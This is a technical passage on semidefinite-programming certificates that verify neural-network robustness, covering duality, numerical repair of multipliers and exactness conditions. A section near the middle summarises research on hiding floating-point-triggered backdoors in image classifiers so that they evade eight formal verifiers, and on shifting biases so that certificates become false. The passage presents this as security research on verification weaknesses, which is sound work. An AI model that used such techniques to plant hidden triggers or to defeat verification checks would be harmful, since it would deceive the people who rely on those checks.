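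Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity. The x₁² terms in the first box term and the second square cancel, as do the x₂² terms in the second box term and the first square. The products of inputs and outputs in the squares cancel with those in the ReLU bracket, and so do the terms in z₁², z₂² and z₁z₂. Only the constant and −(z₁ + z₂) remain.

At x = (1, 0.5), the network computes z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5. The left side is 2.4142 − 2 = 0.4142, and the right side has the following terms:

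| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| 0.8536(1 − x₁²) | 0 |
| 0.3536(1 − x₂²) | 0.2652 |
| 0.3536(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)² | 0.0884 |
| 0.8536(x₁ − 0.4142(z₁ + z₂))² | 0.0251 |
| 0.2071(z₁ + z₂ − 2.4142)² | 0.0355 |
| ReLU bracket | 0 |
| Sum | 0.4142 |

The bound could equal the true maximum only if some forward pass made every term zero at once. No forward pass does, because the last square is zero only when z₁ + z₂ = 2.4142, and the network's output z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 2. The vectors of the relaxed solution do make every term zero. They satisfy 𝐳₁ + 𝐳₂ = 2.4142𝐞, 𝐱₁ = 𝐞 and 𝐱₂ = 𝐳₁ − 𝐳₂, with 𝐱₂ orthogonal to 𝐞.

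The irrational coefficients are not essential. Replace the multipliers by γ₁ = 0.84, γ₂ = 0.35 and λ = 0.7 and complete the squares again:

11831/4900 − (z₁ + z₂) =
 0.84(1 − x₁²) + 0.35(1 − x₂²)
 + 0.35(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)²
 + 0.84(x₁ − (5/12)(z₁ + z₂))²
 + (49/240)(z₁ + z₂ − 120/49)²
 − 0.7[z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + z₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂)].

Every number here is a fraction, so the identity can be checked without rounding. It proves that z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 11831/4900 ≈ 2.4145, which is 0.0003 above the SDP's optimum. Using γ₁ = 0.85 instead would give a bound of 169/70 ≈ 2.4143.

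Rounding can also fail. To two decimals, the optimal multipliers round to 0.85, 0.35 and 0.71, and with these no value of U makes Q positive semidefinite. This is because setting x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2t, z₁ = t and z₂ = −t gives L = 1.2 + 0.02t², which grows without limit as t increases. Solvers routinely return multipliers with small errors of this kind, so a verifier needs a way to correct them.

### Repairing multipliers with the smallest eigenvalue

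The point with large t lies far outside the range of values the network can produce, so we can correct the bound by using that range. If every input and output has known bounds, we can rescale each one to a variable yᵢ between −1 and 1. With N such variables, the vector v = (1, y₁, …, y_N) has squared length at most N + 1. If the smallest eigenvalue of Q is −δ, then vᵀQv ≥ −δ(N + 1), so U + δ(N + 1) is a valid bound on the margin even though U may not be.

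Dathathri and colleagues build this correction into the function they minimize. After rescaling, the Lagrangian has the form c₀ + gᵀy + ½yᵀHy, where c₀, g and H depend on the multipliers. They arrange g and H in a matrix M with the rows (0, gᵀ) and (g, H), and introduce N + 1 further multipliers κ₀, …, κ_N ≥ 0 for the constraints vᵢ² ≤ 1. Let e be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M if that is negative, and zero otherwise. Their bound is

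margin ≤ c₀ + ½ Σᵢ (κᵢ − e).

(They also replace negative summands by zero, but there are none when κ ≥ 0.) The proof takes three steps:

1. The Lagrangian equals c₀ + ½vᵀMv = c₀ + ½Σ κᵢvᵢ² − ½vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v.
2. The last quadratic form is at least e Σ vᵢ², so the Lagrangian is at most c₀ + ½Σ (κᵢ − e)vᵢ².
3. Every factor κᵢ − e is non-negative and every vᵢ² is at most 1, which gives the formula.

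No matrix condition is left. Any κ ≥ 0 and any multipliers with the right signs produce a valid bound.

In the failed example, the outputs lie between 0 and 2, so the rescaled variables are x₁, x₂, z₁ − 1 and z₂ − 1, and c₀ = 1.78. With κ₀ = 1.26 and the rest of κ set to zero, the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M is about −0.0067, and the formula gives 1.78 + ½(1.26 + 5 · 0.0067) ≈ 2.427. The rounding error in the multipliers raises the bound by about 0.013.

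A negative eigenvalue loosens the bound more for a larger network because the formula subtracts e once for every row of the matrix. In a matrix with 1,135 rows, an eigenvalue of −0.001 adds 0.57 to the bound, which may be more than the margin the certificate has to prove. A solver for a large network must therefore push the smallest eigenvalue very close to zero.

The formula also gives a valid bound when all the constraint multipliers are zero. The Lagrangian is then the margin, H is zero, and the best κ gives c₀ + Σ|gᵢ|, the same bound as interval arithmetic on the last layer. For the two neurons, this bound is 4. Dathathri and colleagues start their solver from this point and improve the multipliers by gradient steps. They can stop at any time because every iterate gives a valid bound.

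The soundness of the bound depends on how they compute the smallest eigenvalue. During the search they estimate it with the Lanczos method, a fast iterative procedure that uses trial vectors. The quadratic form at a unit trial vector is never below the smallest eigenvalue, so the estimate can be too high, which makes the correction too small and the bound possibly false. For the bounds they report, they use a full eigendecomposition instead. On a large convolutional network this took 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for the estimate.

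### Rounding errors in the verifier

A full eigendecomposition on a computer still rounds its numbers. Jansson (2007), in *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices*, showed how to obtain a rigorous bound for an SDP from any approximate dual solution. Translated to the present problem, the corrected bound is

U + k · δ · p,

where k is the number of negative eigenvalues of Q, −δ is a lower bound on the smallest of them, and p is a bound on the largest eigenvalue of some optimal or nearly optimal lifted matrix. After rescaling, the diagonal entries of the lifted matrix are at most 1, so p = N + 1 is a safe choice. With a single negative eigenvalue, this is the same correction as before.

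Jansson finds δ by computing an approximate eigendecomposition and then using interval arithmetic to enclose its difference from Q. By Weyl's theorem, a symmetric perturbation moves each eigenvalue by at most the perturbation's norm. The computed eigenvectors are not exactly perpendicular, so that error must be bounded too. The method treats the solver as a black box and runs after it finishes. Such checks are useful even for standard problems. Jansson cites a finding that 32 of 85 problems in a widely used SDP test library are ill-posed, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the data can make them infeasible.

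A newer approach avoids eigenvalues altogether and ends in an exact proof. Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron (2026), in *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules*, warn that the objective value a solver reports need not be a valid bound, since its solution satisfies the constraints only approximately. For the verification SDP, their method amounts to the following:

1. Round the multipliers to fractions, keeping the required signs. The network's weights are binary floating-point numbers and therefore fractions already, so Q can be computed exactly.
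2. Factor the solver's approximation of Q as AAᵀ and round the entries of A to fractions. The product of the rounded factor and its transpose is positive semidefinite by construction.
3. Subtract this product from Q and compute the Frobenius norm f of the difference, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. No eigenvalue of Q can be below −f.
4. Raise the bound from U to U + f(N + 1), or to any fraction above that.

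The last step rests on an identity for variables between −1 and 1:

N + 1 = (1 + Σ yᵢ²) + Σ (1 − yᵢ²).

Multiplying it by f shows that a constant f(N + 1) is enough to add f to every diagonal entry of Q, with the remainder going into the box multipliers. This is the eigenvalue repair written as a certificate. Henrion and colleagues also prove that the factor N + 1 is the smallest possible for a box. At a corner of the box, every term 1 − yᵢ² is zero and the vector v has squared length N + 1, so the sum of squares has to equal the whole constant. If a single ball contains all the variables, the factor drops to 2, however many variables there are.

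In their smallest example, the repair barely weakens the bound. To prove x ≥ −1 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the correct box multiplier is ½. Rounding it to 0.4999 gives a matrix with determinant −10⁻⁸, which is no longer positive semidefinite. The repair gives a valid proof of the slightly weaker bound x ≥ −1 − 2 · 10⁻⁸.

Physicists face the same problem when they use SDPs to prove theorems. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (2025) likewise rounds an approximate solution and does all later steps in exact fractions. *A Hierarchy of Exact Lower Bounds on the Laughlin Spectral Gap* (2026) does this for large SDPs with redundant and ill-conditioned constraints, provided the SDPs are strictly feasible. It also publishes one of its certificates with a program that checks it.

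### When the best multipliers exist

Every certificate also limits what the relaxation itself can do. Replace the products in the identity by the entries of any feasible lifted matrix P. The term vᵀQv becomes ⟨Q, P⟩, which is non-negative because both matrices are positive semidefinite, and the other terms keep their signs. So U is at least the SDP's objective at P. This is weak duality, and it needs no assumptions:

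true worst-case margin ≤ SDP optimum ≤ U for every feasible set of multipliers.

Strong duality means that the second inequality becomes an equality for the best multipliers, at least in the limit. It holds if one of the two problems is strictly feasible (Slater's condition), and the verification problem always has strictly feasible multipliers. To construct them, one can set λ, μ and ν to 1 for every neuron, choose the box multipliers γ large enough to make the lower right part of Q positive definite, and then choose U large enough to make all of Q positive definite. In a deeper network, the same construction works backwards from the last layer, with larger values of λ in each earlier layer. Hence the two optimal values agree for every finite input box, and some lifted matrix attains them.

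The construction depends on writing the input box in quadratic form. Josz and Henrion (2014), in *Strong duality in Lasserre's hierarchy for polynomial optimization*, discuss an example by Schweighofer that shows why. The problem is to minimize x₁x₂ subject to −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 0. The second constraint forces x₂ = 0, so the problem and its semidefinite relaxation both have the value 0, but no multipliers prove any lower bound. Because the bounds on x₁ are linear, no constraint supplies a term in x₁², so the product x₁x₂ makes the matrix indefinite whatever the multipliers are.

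Adding the redundant constraint x₁² ≤ 1 closes this gap. For every t > 0,

x₁x₂ + t = t(1 − x₁²) + t(x₁ + x₂/(2t))² + (1/(4t))(−x₂²),

which proves x₁x₂ ≥ −t. Josz and Henrion show in general that a redundant ball constraint removes the duality gap even if the feasible set has no interior, and Henrion and colleagues extend the result to quadratic box constraints.

In this example t can be as small as one likes but not zero, so the best multipliers don't exist. The same thing can happen in a network. Let an input x have the bounds l = u = 0, as for a black pixel that the attacker may not change, and let z = max(x, 0). The output is always 0. For every λ > 0,

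1/(3λ) − z = λ(x − z/2)² + (3λ/4)(z − 2/(3λ))² + λ(−x²) − λz(z − x),

so the multipliers λ = γ prove z ≤ 1/(3λ). Larger multipliers give better bounds, but none prove z ≤ 0. That would need a zero in the top left corner of Q, a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros in that whole row, and the entry for z in that row is −½(1 + μ + ν).

This cannot happen if the lifted problem is strictly feasible, meaning that some feasible P is positive definite and satisfies all the inequalities strictly. Optimal multipliers then exist and form a bounded set. The fixed pixel rules out strict feasibility because P[x²] = 0 in every feasible matrix. Azuma and colleagues use a different sufficient condition for equal optimal values, namely that both problems have optimal solutions and the set of dual optimal solutions is bounded.

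A certificate is valid even when no optimal multipliers exist. Proving robustness requires only multipliers that give some U below zero, and these exist whenever the SDP's optimum is negative. However, a solver approaching an unattained optimum produces ever larger multipliers, and rounding errors grow with them. Substituting a fixed pixel's value before building the SDP avoids this problem for that pixel. Ueda and colleagues study how deep networks lose strict feasibility.

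### What a certificate leaves open

If the right class in the two-neuron example always scores 2.2 and the wrong class scores z₁ + z₂, the true worst-case margin is −0.2, so the network is robust. The best certificate gives an upper bound of 2.414 − 2.2 = 0.214 on this margin, which is positive and so does not prove robustness. By weak duality, no other multipliers for this SDP can improve the bound, so proving robustness requires a tighter relaxation or an exact method. The multipliers also do not provide an adversarial input, even when one exists.

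The bound also stops at the edge of the box. For the single neuron with inputs from −3 to −1, the certificate guarantees a margin of at most −0.375, but at x = 0.6 the margin is 0.1 and the network changes its answer. The multipliers themselves can sometimes serve another box. If the two-neuron network has to handle inputs with |x₁| ≤ a and |x₂| ≤ a, replacing 1 by a² in the two box terms changes only the constant, and the old multipliers prove

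z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.4142 + 1.2071(a² − 1).

For a = 1.1 this gives a bound of 2.668, which is weaker than the SDP's optimum of 2.656 for that box. This is a new certificate, and it still applies only to inputs in its own box.

A certificate also cannot establish the true label, because it only compares the scores of two named classes. In a benchmark, the class y* comes from the label someone gave the image. In use, nobody knows the label, so y* can only be the network's own answer. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, a valid certificate may prove that it makes the same mistake on the whole box. Benchmarks therefore usually report verified accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier certifies it. The certificate doesn't show that every image in the box depicts the same object, so ε has to be chosen to ensure this.

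### The network that actually runs

All the identities above hold for real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point. An exact rational certificate eliminates rounding error in the verifier but doesn't account for rounding in the network.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this difference. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right, gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A neuron that computes this sum detects the machine's precision, and other neurons can use its output to switch on a backdoor. Szász and colleagues inserted such detectors into a handwritten-digit classifier, which then had an accuracy of 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Other detectors responded to the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can vary with the processor, software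 library and batch size.

They then gave the networks to eight well-known verifiers. All eight missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the three triggered by the order of addition. None of them used a semidefinite method, but an SDP certificate has the same weakness because it describes the same real-number network. Szász and colleagues stress that verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the proof would still apply to the real-number network rather than the one people run.

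Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier on three ordinarily trained image classifiers without backdoors. The certifier bounds how fast the scores can change, computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. A search found false certificates, but only for perturbations between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. It found none among the test images at the perturbation sizes used in practice.

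Murray then added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer, which leaves the network almost unchanged in real arithmetic. In floating point, rounding such large numbers erases small differences between scores. The altered digit classifier kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the floating-point network classified differently. Using 4,000,000 in the same kind of change to a classifier of small colour photographs, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Both counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples.

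For an honestly trained network with comfortable margins, rounding is unlikely to overturn a certificate. If someone untrusted supplied the weights, a certificate for the real-number network offers much less assurance. Murray separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the allowed set, and requires the margin to exceed that bound. The same rule can be used with an SDP certificate. If rounding changes the difference between two scores by at most ρ on the whole box, then U < −ρ proves robustness for the running network. The bound ρ must hold for the precision and every order of addition that the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues expect that practical methods will have to assume a good deal about the hardware and software, preferably that they always perform the same operations in the same order.

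## When the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer

Zhang and Azuma et al. each found conditions under which the SDP is exact for networks with one hidden layer, though their definitions of exactness differ slightly.

### Two senses of exactness

The relaxation is exact in the weaker sense if the SDP and the original problem have the same optimal value. This happens precisely when some optimal matrix of the SDP has rank one, because a worst-case input always lifts to a feasible rank-one matrix, which is optimal when the two values are equal. Azuma and colleagues prove exactness in this sense.

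Zhang also requires the rank-one matrix to be the only optimal one, because the aim is a certificate that comes with an adversarial input attaining its bound. Equal optimal values don't guarantee that a solver will find such an input. In the earlier example of maximizing |x| for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the relaxation is exact only in the weaker sense that the optimal values are equal.

In the vector picture, the stronger sense means that the vectors of every optimal solution lie on the line through 𝐞. This fails if there are two different rank-one optima. If they assign different values x and x′ to some variable, the average of the two matrices is also optimal, and in it that variable's vector has height (x + x′)/2 and a nonzero sideways component (x − x′)/2.

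### Aiming at a target output

One can also measure robustness by the distance from the clean input x̂ to the nearest adversarial input:

minimize ‖x − x̂‖ subject to cᵀf(x) + d ≥ 0.

Here f(x) is the vector of hidden outputs, cᵀf(x) + d is the wrong class's margin, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If the minimum exceeds ε, the network is robust on the ball of radius ε around x̂. The relaxation gives a lower bound on this minimum, so a bound above ε also proves robustness.

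Zhang found this relaxation often loose in practice and analysed a modified problem instead:

minimize ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖f(x) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ.

The input must now bring the hidden outputs within distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ. The usual problem is the limit of this one as ρ grows. The outputs for which the wrong class wins or ties form a half-space, and the ball with centre

ẑ = (ρ/‖c‖ − d/‖c‖²)c

and radius ρ lies inside it and touches its boundary. As ρ increases, the ball fills the half-space. For any finite ρ, an input that satisfies the modified constraint also satisfies the usual one, so the modified problem's true minimum is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial input.

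### Escaping from under a dome

For a single neuron z = max(x, 0) and a target ẑ > ρ, the SDP minimizes the distance between 𝐱 and x̂𝐞, where 𝐳 must lie in the spherical cap determined by 𝐱 and within ρ of ẑ𝐞. Zhang solves this as two nested projections.

The inner problem is to find the point of the cap nearest to ẑ𝐞 for a fixed 𝐱. The cap is solid here because Zhang uses the inequality z(z − s) ≤ 0. The sphere has centre 𝐱/2 and radius |𝐱|/2, so if the target is above the base of the cap, its distance from the cap is |ẑ𝐞 − 𝐱/2| − |𝐱|/2. If the target is below the base, the nearest point is straight above it, at distance max(x, 0) − ẑ. In every case, the distance is the larger of these two expressions.

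The outer projection finds the nearest 𝐱 for which this distance is at most ρ. Doubling the first expression gives

|𝐱 − 2ẑ𝐞| − |𝐱| ≤ 2ρ.

The left side is the difference between the distances from 𝐱 to two fixed points, 2ẑ𝐞 and the origin. The boundary of the allowed region is therefore one sheet of a hyperboloid. The forbidden vectors fill a dome that peaks on the axis at height ẑ − ρ and widens downwards without end. The other expression adds a flat ceiling at height ẑ + ρ.

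If x̂ is below ẑ − ρ, the point x̂𝐞 is under the dome. A real input can only move along the axis, so it must leave through the top, at a distance of ẑ − ρ − x̂. The relaxed vector can also leave through the side. The relaxation is exact if the top is the nearest exit, which holds when x̂𝐞 is no further from the top than the dome's radius of curvature there, (ẑ² − ρ²)/ρ. This condition simplifies to

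ẑ − x̂ ≤ ẑ²/ρ.

From a starting point deeper under the dome, the way out through the side is shorter.

### The one-neuron theorem

Zhang derives the same condition algebraically, with a strict inequality, and adds the cases without a dome. The theorem states that the SDP is exact, with a unique rank-one solution, if and only if

- ρ ≥ |ẑ|, or
- ρ < ẑ/(1 − min(0, x̂/ẑ)).

The first condition removes the dome and leaves only the ceiling. For a positive target, the second condition reduces to ρ < ẑ when x̂ ≥ 0, so a neuron that is active at the clean input never causes a gap. When x̂ is negative, the condition becomes ρ < ẑ²/(ẑ + |x̂|), and the relaxation is loose over a wider range of radii as x̂ decreases.

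Let x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1. At ρ = 0.4, the neuron must output at least 0.6, so the input must move from −1 to 0.6, a distance of 1.6. The dome's radius of curvature at the top is 0.84/0.4 = 2.1, which is more than 1.6, so the SDP is exact. At ρ = 0.75, the true distance is 1.25, but the radius of curvature is about 0.58, and the SDP is not exact. It returns √1.3125 ≈ 1.146.

| ρ | True distance | SDP |
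|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.386 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the SDP's value is √(3 − 3ρ²). At ρ = 0.5, both distances are 1.5 and the top of the dome is the only nearest point, so the loose range starts just above 0.5, although ρ = 0.5 is classed as loose under Zhang's strict inequality.

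The relaxed solution at ρ = 0.75 has 𝐱 ≈ (−0.125, 0.740) and 𝐳 ≈ (0.292, 0.247), where the first coordinate is the height. The relaxed output is positive even though the relaxed input is negative. A real neuron with input −0.125 outputs 0, which is 1 away from the target, more than the permitted 0.75, so this solution does not give a valid input.

The gap is largest just below ρ = 1 because the true distance jumps there. When ρ < 1, the neuron must become active, so the input must move by more than 1. At ρ = 1, an output of 0 is acceptable, so the input need not move. The SDP can't reproduce this jump because its squared distance is a convex function of ρ², which is the right-hand side of a constraint in a convex program. The squared distance instead falls steadily to zero.

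### The one-layer theorem

For a layer max(Wx, 0), each neuron contributes its own hyperboloid, and the relaxed input vectors must escape from all of them at once. This problem has no closed-form solution in general, so Zhang gives only sufficient conditions. The SDP is exact, with a unique rank-one solution, if

- ρ ≥ ‖max(Wx̂, 0) − ẑ‖, or
- ρ < ẑₘᵢₙ/(2(1 + κ)) and every coordinate of Wx̂ − ẑ is smaller in size than ẑₘᵢₙ²/(2ρκ).

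Here ẑₘᵢₙ is the smallest coordinate of the target, and κ = ‖W‖² · ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The number κ is 1 when the rows of W are perpendicular and equally long, and it grows as they come closer to being linearly dependent.

The first condition describes a trivial problem, because the clean input already meets the target and the distance is zero. The second requires a target at which every neuron is clearly active, a small radius, and a clean input whose pre-activations are not too far from the target. For the single neuron with x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, this second condition guarantees exactness only for ρ < 0.25, half the range that the one-neuron theorem gives.

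The network with z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) has a weight matrix with perpendicular rows and κ = 1. Starting from x̂ = (0, 0), the theorem guarantees that the SDP finds the nearest input whose outputs lie within 0.2 of (1, 1). That input is about (0.859, 0). For the same network, the SDP's bound on z₁ + z₂ over the box was 2.414, while the true maximum is 2. Exactness for one objective and input set therefore doesn't imply exactness for another.

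The assumptions are quite restrictive, although Zhang calls them mild. WWᵀ has an inverse only if the rows of W are linearly independent, which is impossible in a layer with more neurons than inputs. When ρ is smaller than ẑₘᵢₙ, every acceptable output is also positive in every coordinate, so the max has no effect and the original problem is to find the nearest point of the convex set ‖Wx − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ. The theorem therefore covers only problems that are easy without the SDP.

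### Experiments on handwritten digits

The experiments suggest that the relaxation is exact in more cases than the theorem covers. Zhang trained two networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and solved the modified problem for their first layers. One network had fully connected layers of 50 neurons and took images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. The other was convolutional, with 16 filters in its first layer, and took the full 28-by-28 images.

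There were 1,000 instances for each radius ρ. The clean input x̂ was an image held out from training, and the target ẑ was the network's output on the previous image, so some input always reached the target. An instance counted as a success if the largest eigenvalue of the solution matrix was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

MOSEK took 5 to 20 minutes to solve each instance for the fully connected network. For the convolutional network, Zhang used a custom method that keeps only two numbers per variable, the height of its vector and one sideways component, and optimizes them locally. These runs took 15 to 60 minutes each. If the sideways components of all the inputs are zero at a local optimum that meets the usual first- and second-order conditions, then by a known theorem the solution is also optimal for the full SDP.

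For a single layer of the fully connected network, failures were most common at intermediate values of ρ, as in the one-neuron example. At large ρ, the problem became trivial and the relaxation was exact. For a single layer of the convolutional network, the success rate reached 100%, although the custom method did worse at very small and very large radii, partly for numerical reasons.

The theorem's second condition can't explain these successes. The fully connected network has 50 neurons for 49 pixels, and the first convolutional layer has more than 2,700 neurons for 784 pixels, so WWᵀ has no inverse in either case. Also, a target taken from a real image has ẑₘᵢₙ = 0 if any neuron is inactive on that image.

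### Back to the usual robustness problem

A one-neuron calculation shows what happens as ρ grows without limit. Suppose the clean input is x̂ = −k with k > 0, and the wrong class wins once the neuron outputs at least τ > 0. The true distance is k + τ. In the SDP, the highest output available to a vector 𝐱 is (x + |𝐱|)/2, so |𝐱| must be at least 2τ − x. If x is at most 2τ, squaring gives

|𝐱 + k𝐞|² ≥ (2τ − x)² + 2kx + k² = (x − 2τ + k)² + 4kτ.

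A larger x is already further than k + τ from the starting point. For τ ≤ k the relaxed distance is therefore 2√(kτ), which 𝐱 attains at height x = 2τ − k. This is twice the geometric mean of k and τ, while the true distance is twice their arithmetic mean. With k = 1 and τ = 0.25, the SDP's distance is 1 instead of 1.25, so it can't certify this neuron for changes of up to 1.1. The SDP is exact when the output has to become large (τ ≥ k), and it works worst when a neuron that is far from active has to produce only a small output.

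With more neurons, exactness for the modified problem doesn't imply exactness for the usual one. Zhang shows that the modified SDP's distance is never smaller than the usual SDP's. The true distances for the two problems converge as ρ grows, but the usual SDP may still give a smaller value. If the usual SDP is exact, however, the modified one is exact in the limit.

Zhang also approximated the usual problem numerically, using balls of growing radius ρ inside the half-space and a network with one layer of 50 neurons. The relaxed distance matched the distance to the input recovered from the solution for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and again for ρ ≥ 60. Between 0.4 and 60, the relaxation was loose and the network's output for the recovered input fell outside the target ball. That input was still always an adversarial example, because its margin had the required sign. Below 0.07, the SDP had no feasible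 matrix, which proves that no input could reach the target.

These results use Euclidean distance, whereas an input box limits the largest change to any one coordinate. Zhang reports that Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues studied the same SDP with the largest coordinate change as the distance, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (2020).

### Exact bounds on a linear objective

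Azuma and colleagues keep the usual linear objective and restrict the network or its inputs instead. Their 2025 paper treats three cases.

For a single neuron, the condition for exactness is that the pre-activation at the centre of the input interval is non-negative. In the vector picture, if the pre-activation ranges from l to u, then 𝐬 lies in a ball with centre m𝐞 and radius r, where m = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2. When m ≥ 0, neither the height nor the length of 𝐬 can exceed m + r = u, so the relaxed output (s + |𝐬|)/2 is at most u, the true maximum. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the bound on the largest output is exact whenever l ≥ −3u, which is the rule τ ≥ k in another form. The bound on the smallest output is always exact, because the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s already enforce it.

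For a ball or ellipsoid of inputs, the paper states that the relaxation is exact with no condition on the centre or the biases, which is too general. An interval, which is a one-dimensional ball, gives a counterexample. For a neuron z = max(x, 0) with −5 ≤ x ≤ 1, the SDP allows an output of 1.125, while the true maximum is 1. A later paper by Azuma and colleagues describes this case for a single neuron only.

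With several neurons, even a ball centred at zero isn't enough for the relaxation to be exact. Let three neurons without biases have the weights (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), and maximize the sum of their outputs over x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The true maximum is 1. In the SDP, the two inputs can be perpendicular vectors of length √½, which makes each pre-activation a vector of length √½. The pre-activations sum to zero, so the relaxed sum is 3√½/2 ≈ 1.061.

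When the inputs form a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, each neuron has its own input, so the problem separates into one-neuron problems. The proof of exactness again assumes that every neuron's pre-activation is non-negative at the centre of the box. The two-neuron network with the bound 2.414 meets this assumption, since both pre-activations are zero there, but its weight matrix is not diagonal because the neurons share their inputs.

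These conditions apply directly to the worst-case margin, but few trained networks meet them. In a fully connected layer, every neuron is connected to every input, and many neurons are inactive on a typical image.

The later paper by Azuma and colleagues permits some sharing, at the price of a stronger relaxation. Its certificates may use polynomials of degree two as multipliers instead of plain numbers. Neurons that never switch on the box do not count. Each of the others may share inputs with at most one other neuron, and three further conditions apply:

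- The shared inputs must enter both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a factor.
- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron's remaining inputs must still be able to switch it on or off.
- The objective may depend on the inputs of such a pair only through the weighted sums that the neurons themselves use.

The two-neuron network fails the first of these, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are different combinations of the shared inputs. The paper's own example has four inputs between −1 and 1 and the neurons

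s₁ = x₁/2 + x₂,  s₂ = −x₁/2 + x₃,  s₃ = x₄,  s₄ = x₂ + 2.

The objective is z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃ + z₄. Its true maximum is 6.5, at x = (−1, 1, 1, −1), and the stronger relaxation attains this value. Shor's relaxation is not exact, since it allows at least 6.506 even when s₄ replaces the output of the always-active fourth neuron. Tilting the vectors of x₁, x₂ and x₃ away from the axis lengthens the first pre-activation vector, which raises the objective by more than the loss of height and the slight shortening of the second pre-activation vector lower it. Azuma and colleagues leave open the case where a neuron shares inputs with two or more others.

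## Why depth loosens the bound and strains the solver

The exactness theorems of Zhang and of Azuma and colleagues apply only to networks with one hidden layer. Adding a second layer usually makes the relaxation inexact, even when that layer computes nothing new. With ten or more layers, a standard solver may not finish.

### A chain of two neurons

Applying the ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the first output is never negative. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let z₁ = max(x, 0) and z₂ = max(z₁, 0). At x = 0, both outputs are 0, but the relaxed set also allows positive values for each, and the largest value it allows is greater for z₂ than for z₁.

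In the vector picture, a neuron's output vector 𝐳 lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to the pre-activation vector 𝐬. The triangle with corners 0, 𝐳 and 𝐬 therefore has a right angle at 𝐳, so |𝐳| = |𝐬| cos α, where α is the angle between 𝐳 and 𝐬. A layer can thus turn a vector towards 𝐞 by an angle α if it also shortens the vector by the factor cos α. The height of the final vector is its length times the cosine of its angle to 𝐞.

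At x = 0, the input box lets 𝐱 be a unit vector pointing sideways, at 90° to 𝐞. With one layer, the 90° splits into one turn and the final angle to 𝐞. A product of cosines whose angles have a fixed sum is largest when the angles are equal, so the highest relaxed output is cos² 45° = 0.5. With two layers the 90° splits into three parts, and the highest output is

cos³ 30° = 3√3/8 ≈ 0.650.

This solution has the following lifted matrix:

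| | 1 | x | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.650 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| z₁ | 0.433 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.563 |
| z₂ | 0.650 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.563 |

The first neuron's relaxed value, which is the height of 𝐳₁, is 0.433, although it could reach 0.5. The entry for z₁², which is the squared length of 𝐳₁, is 0.75, four times the square of 0.433. At height 0.5, this entry would be 0.5. The second neuron's highest output is half the sum of the height and length of 𝐳₁, so the extra length raises it more than the lost height lowers it. An error in one neuron's square thus becomes an error in the next neuron's value.

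An intermediate bound limits this trade. The bounds 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 in quadratic form give |𝐳₁|² ≤ z₁, which forces the first turn to be at least 45°. The remaining 45° splits into two equal parts, and the highest output falls to

cos 45° · cos² 22.5° = (1 + √2)/4 ≈ 0.604.

Interval arithmetic that stops at the pre-activation gives the looser bounds −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1, which imply only |𝐳₁|² ≤ 1 and don't help.

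The triangle relaxation allows z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is 0.5 at x = 0. Under its bounds, the second neuron is always active, so z₂ = z₁ and the limit stays at 0.5. For a chain of L layers at x = 0, Shor's relaxation allows an output of up to cosᴸ⁺¹(90°/(L + 1)) without intermediate bounds and √½ · cosᴸ(45°/L) with them.

| Layers | Triangle | SDP with intermediate bounds | SDP without them |
|---|---|---|---|
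| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.686 | 0.894 |

Many small turns together shorten the vector very little. As the chain grows, the largest output that the SDP without intermediate bounds allows at x = 0 therefore approaches 1, which is the largest true output anywhere in the box. With intermediate bounds, it approaches √½ ≈ 0.707.

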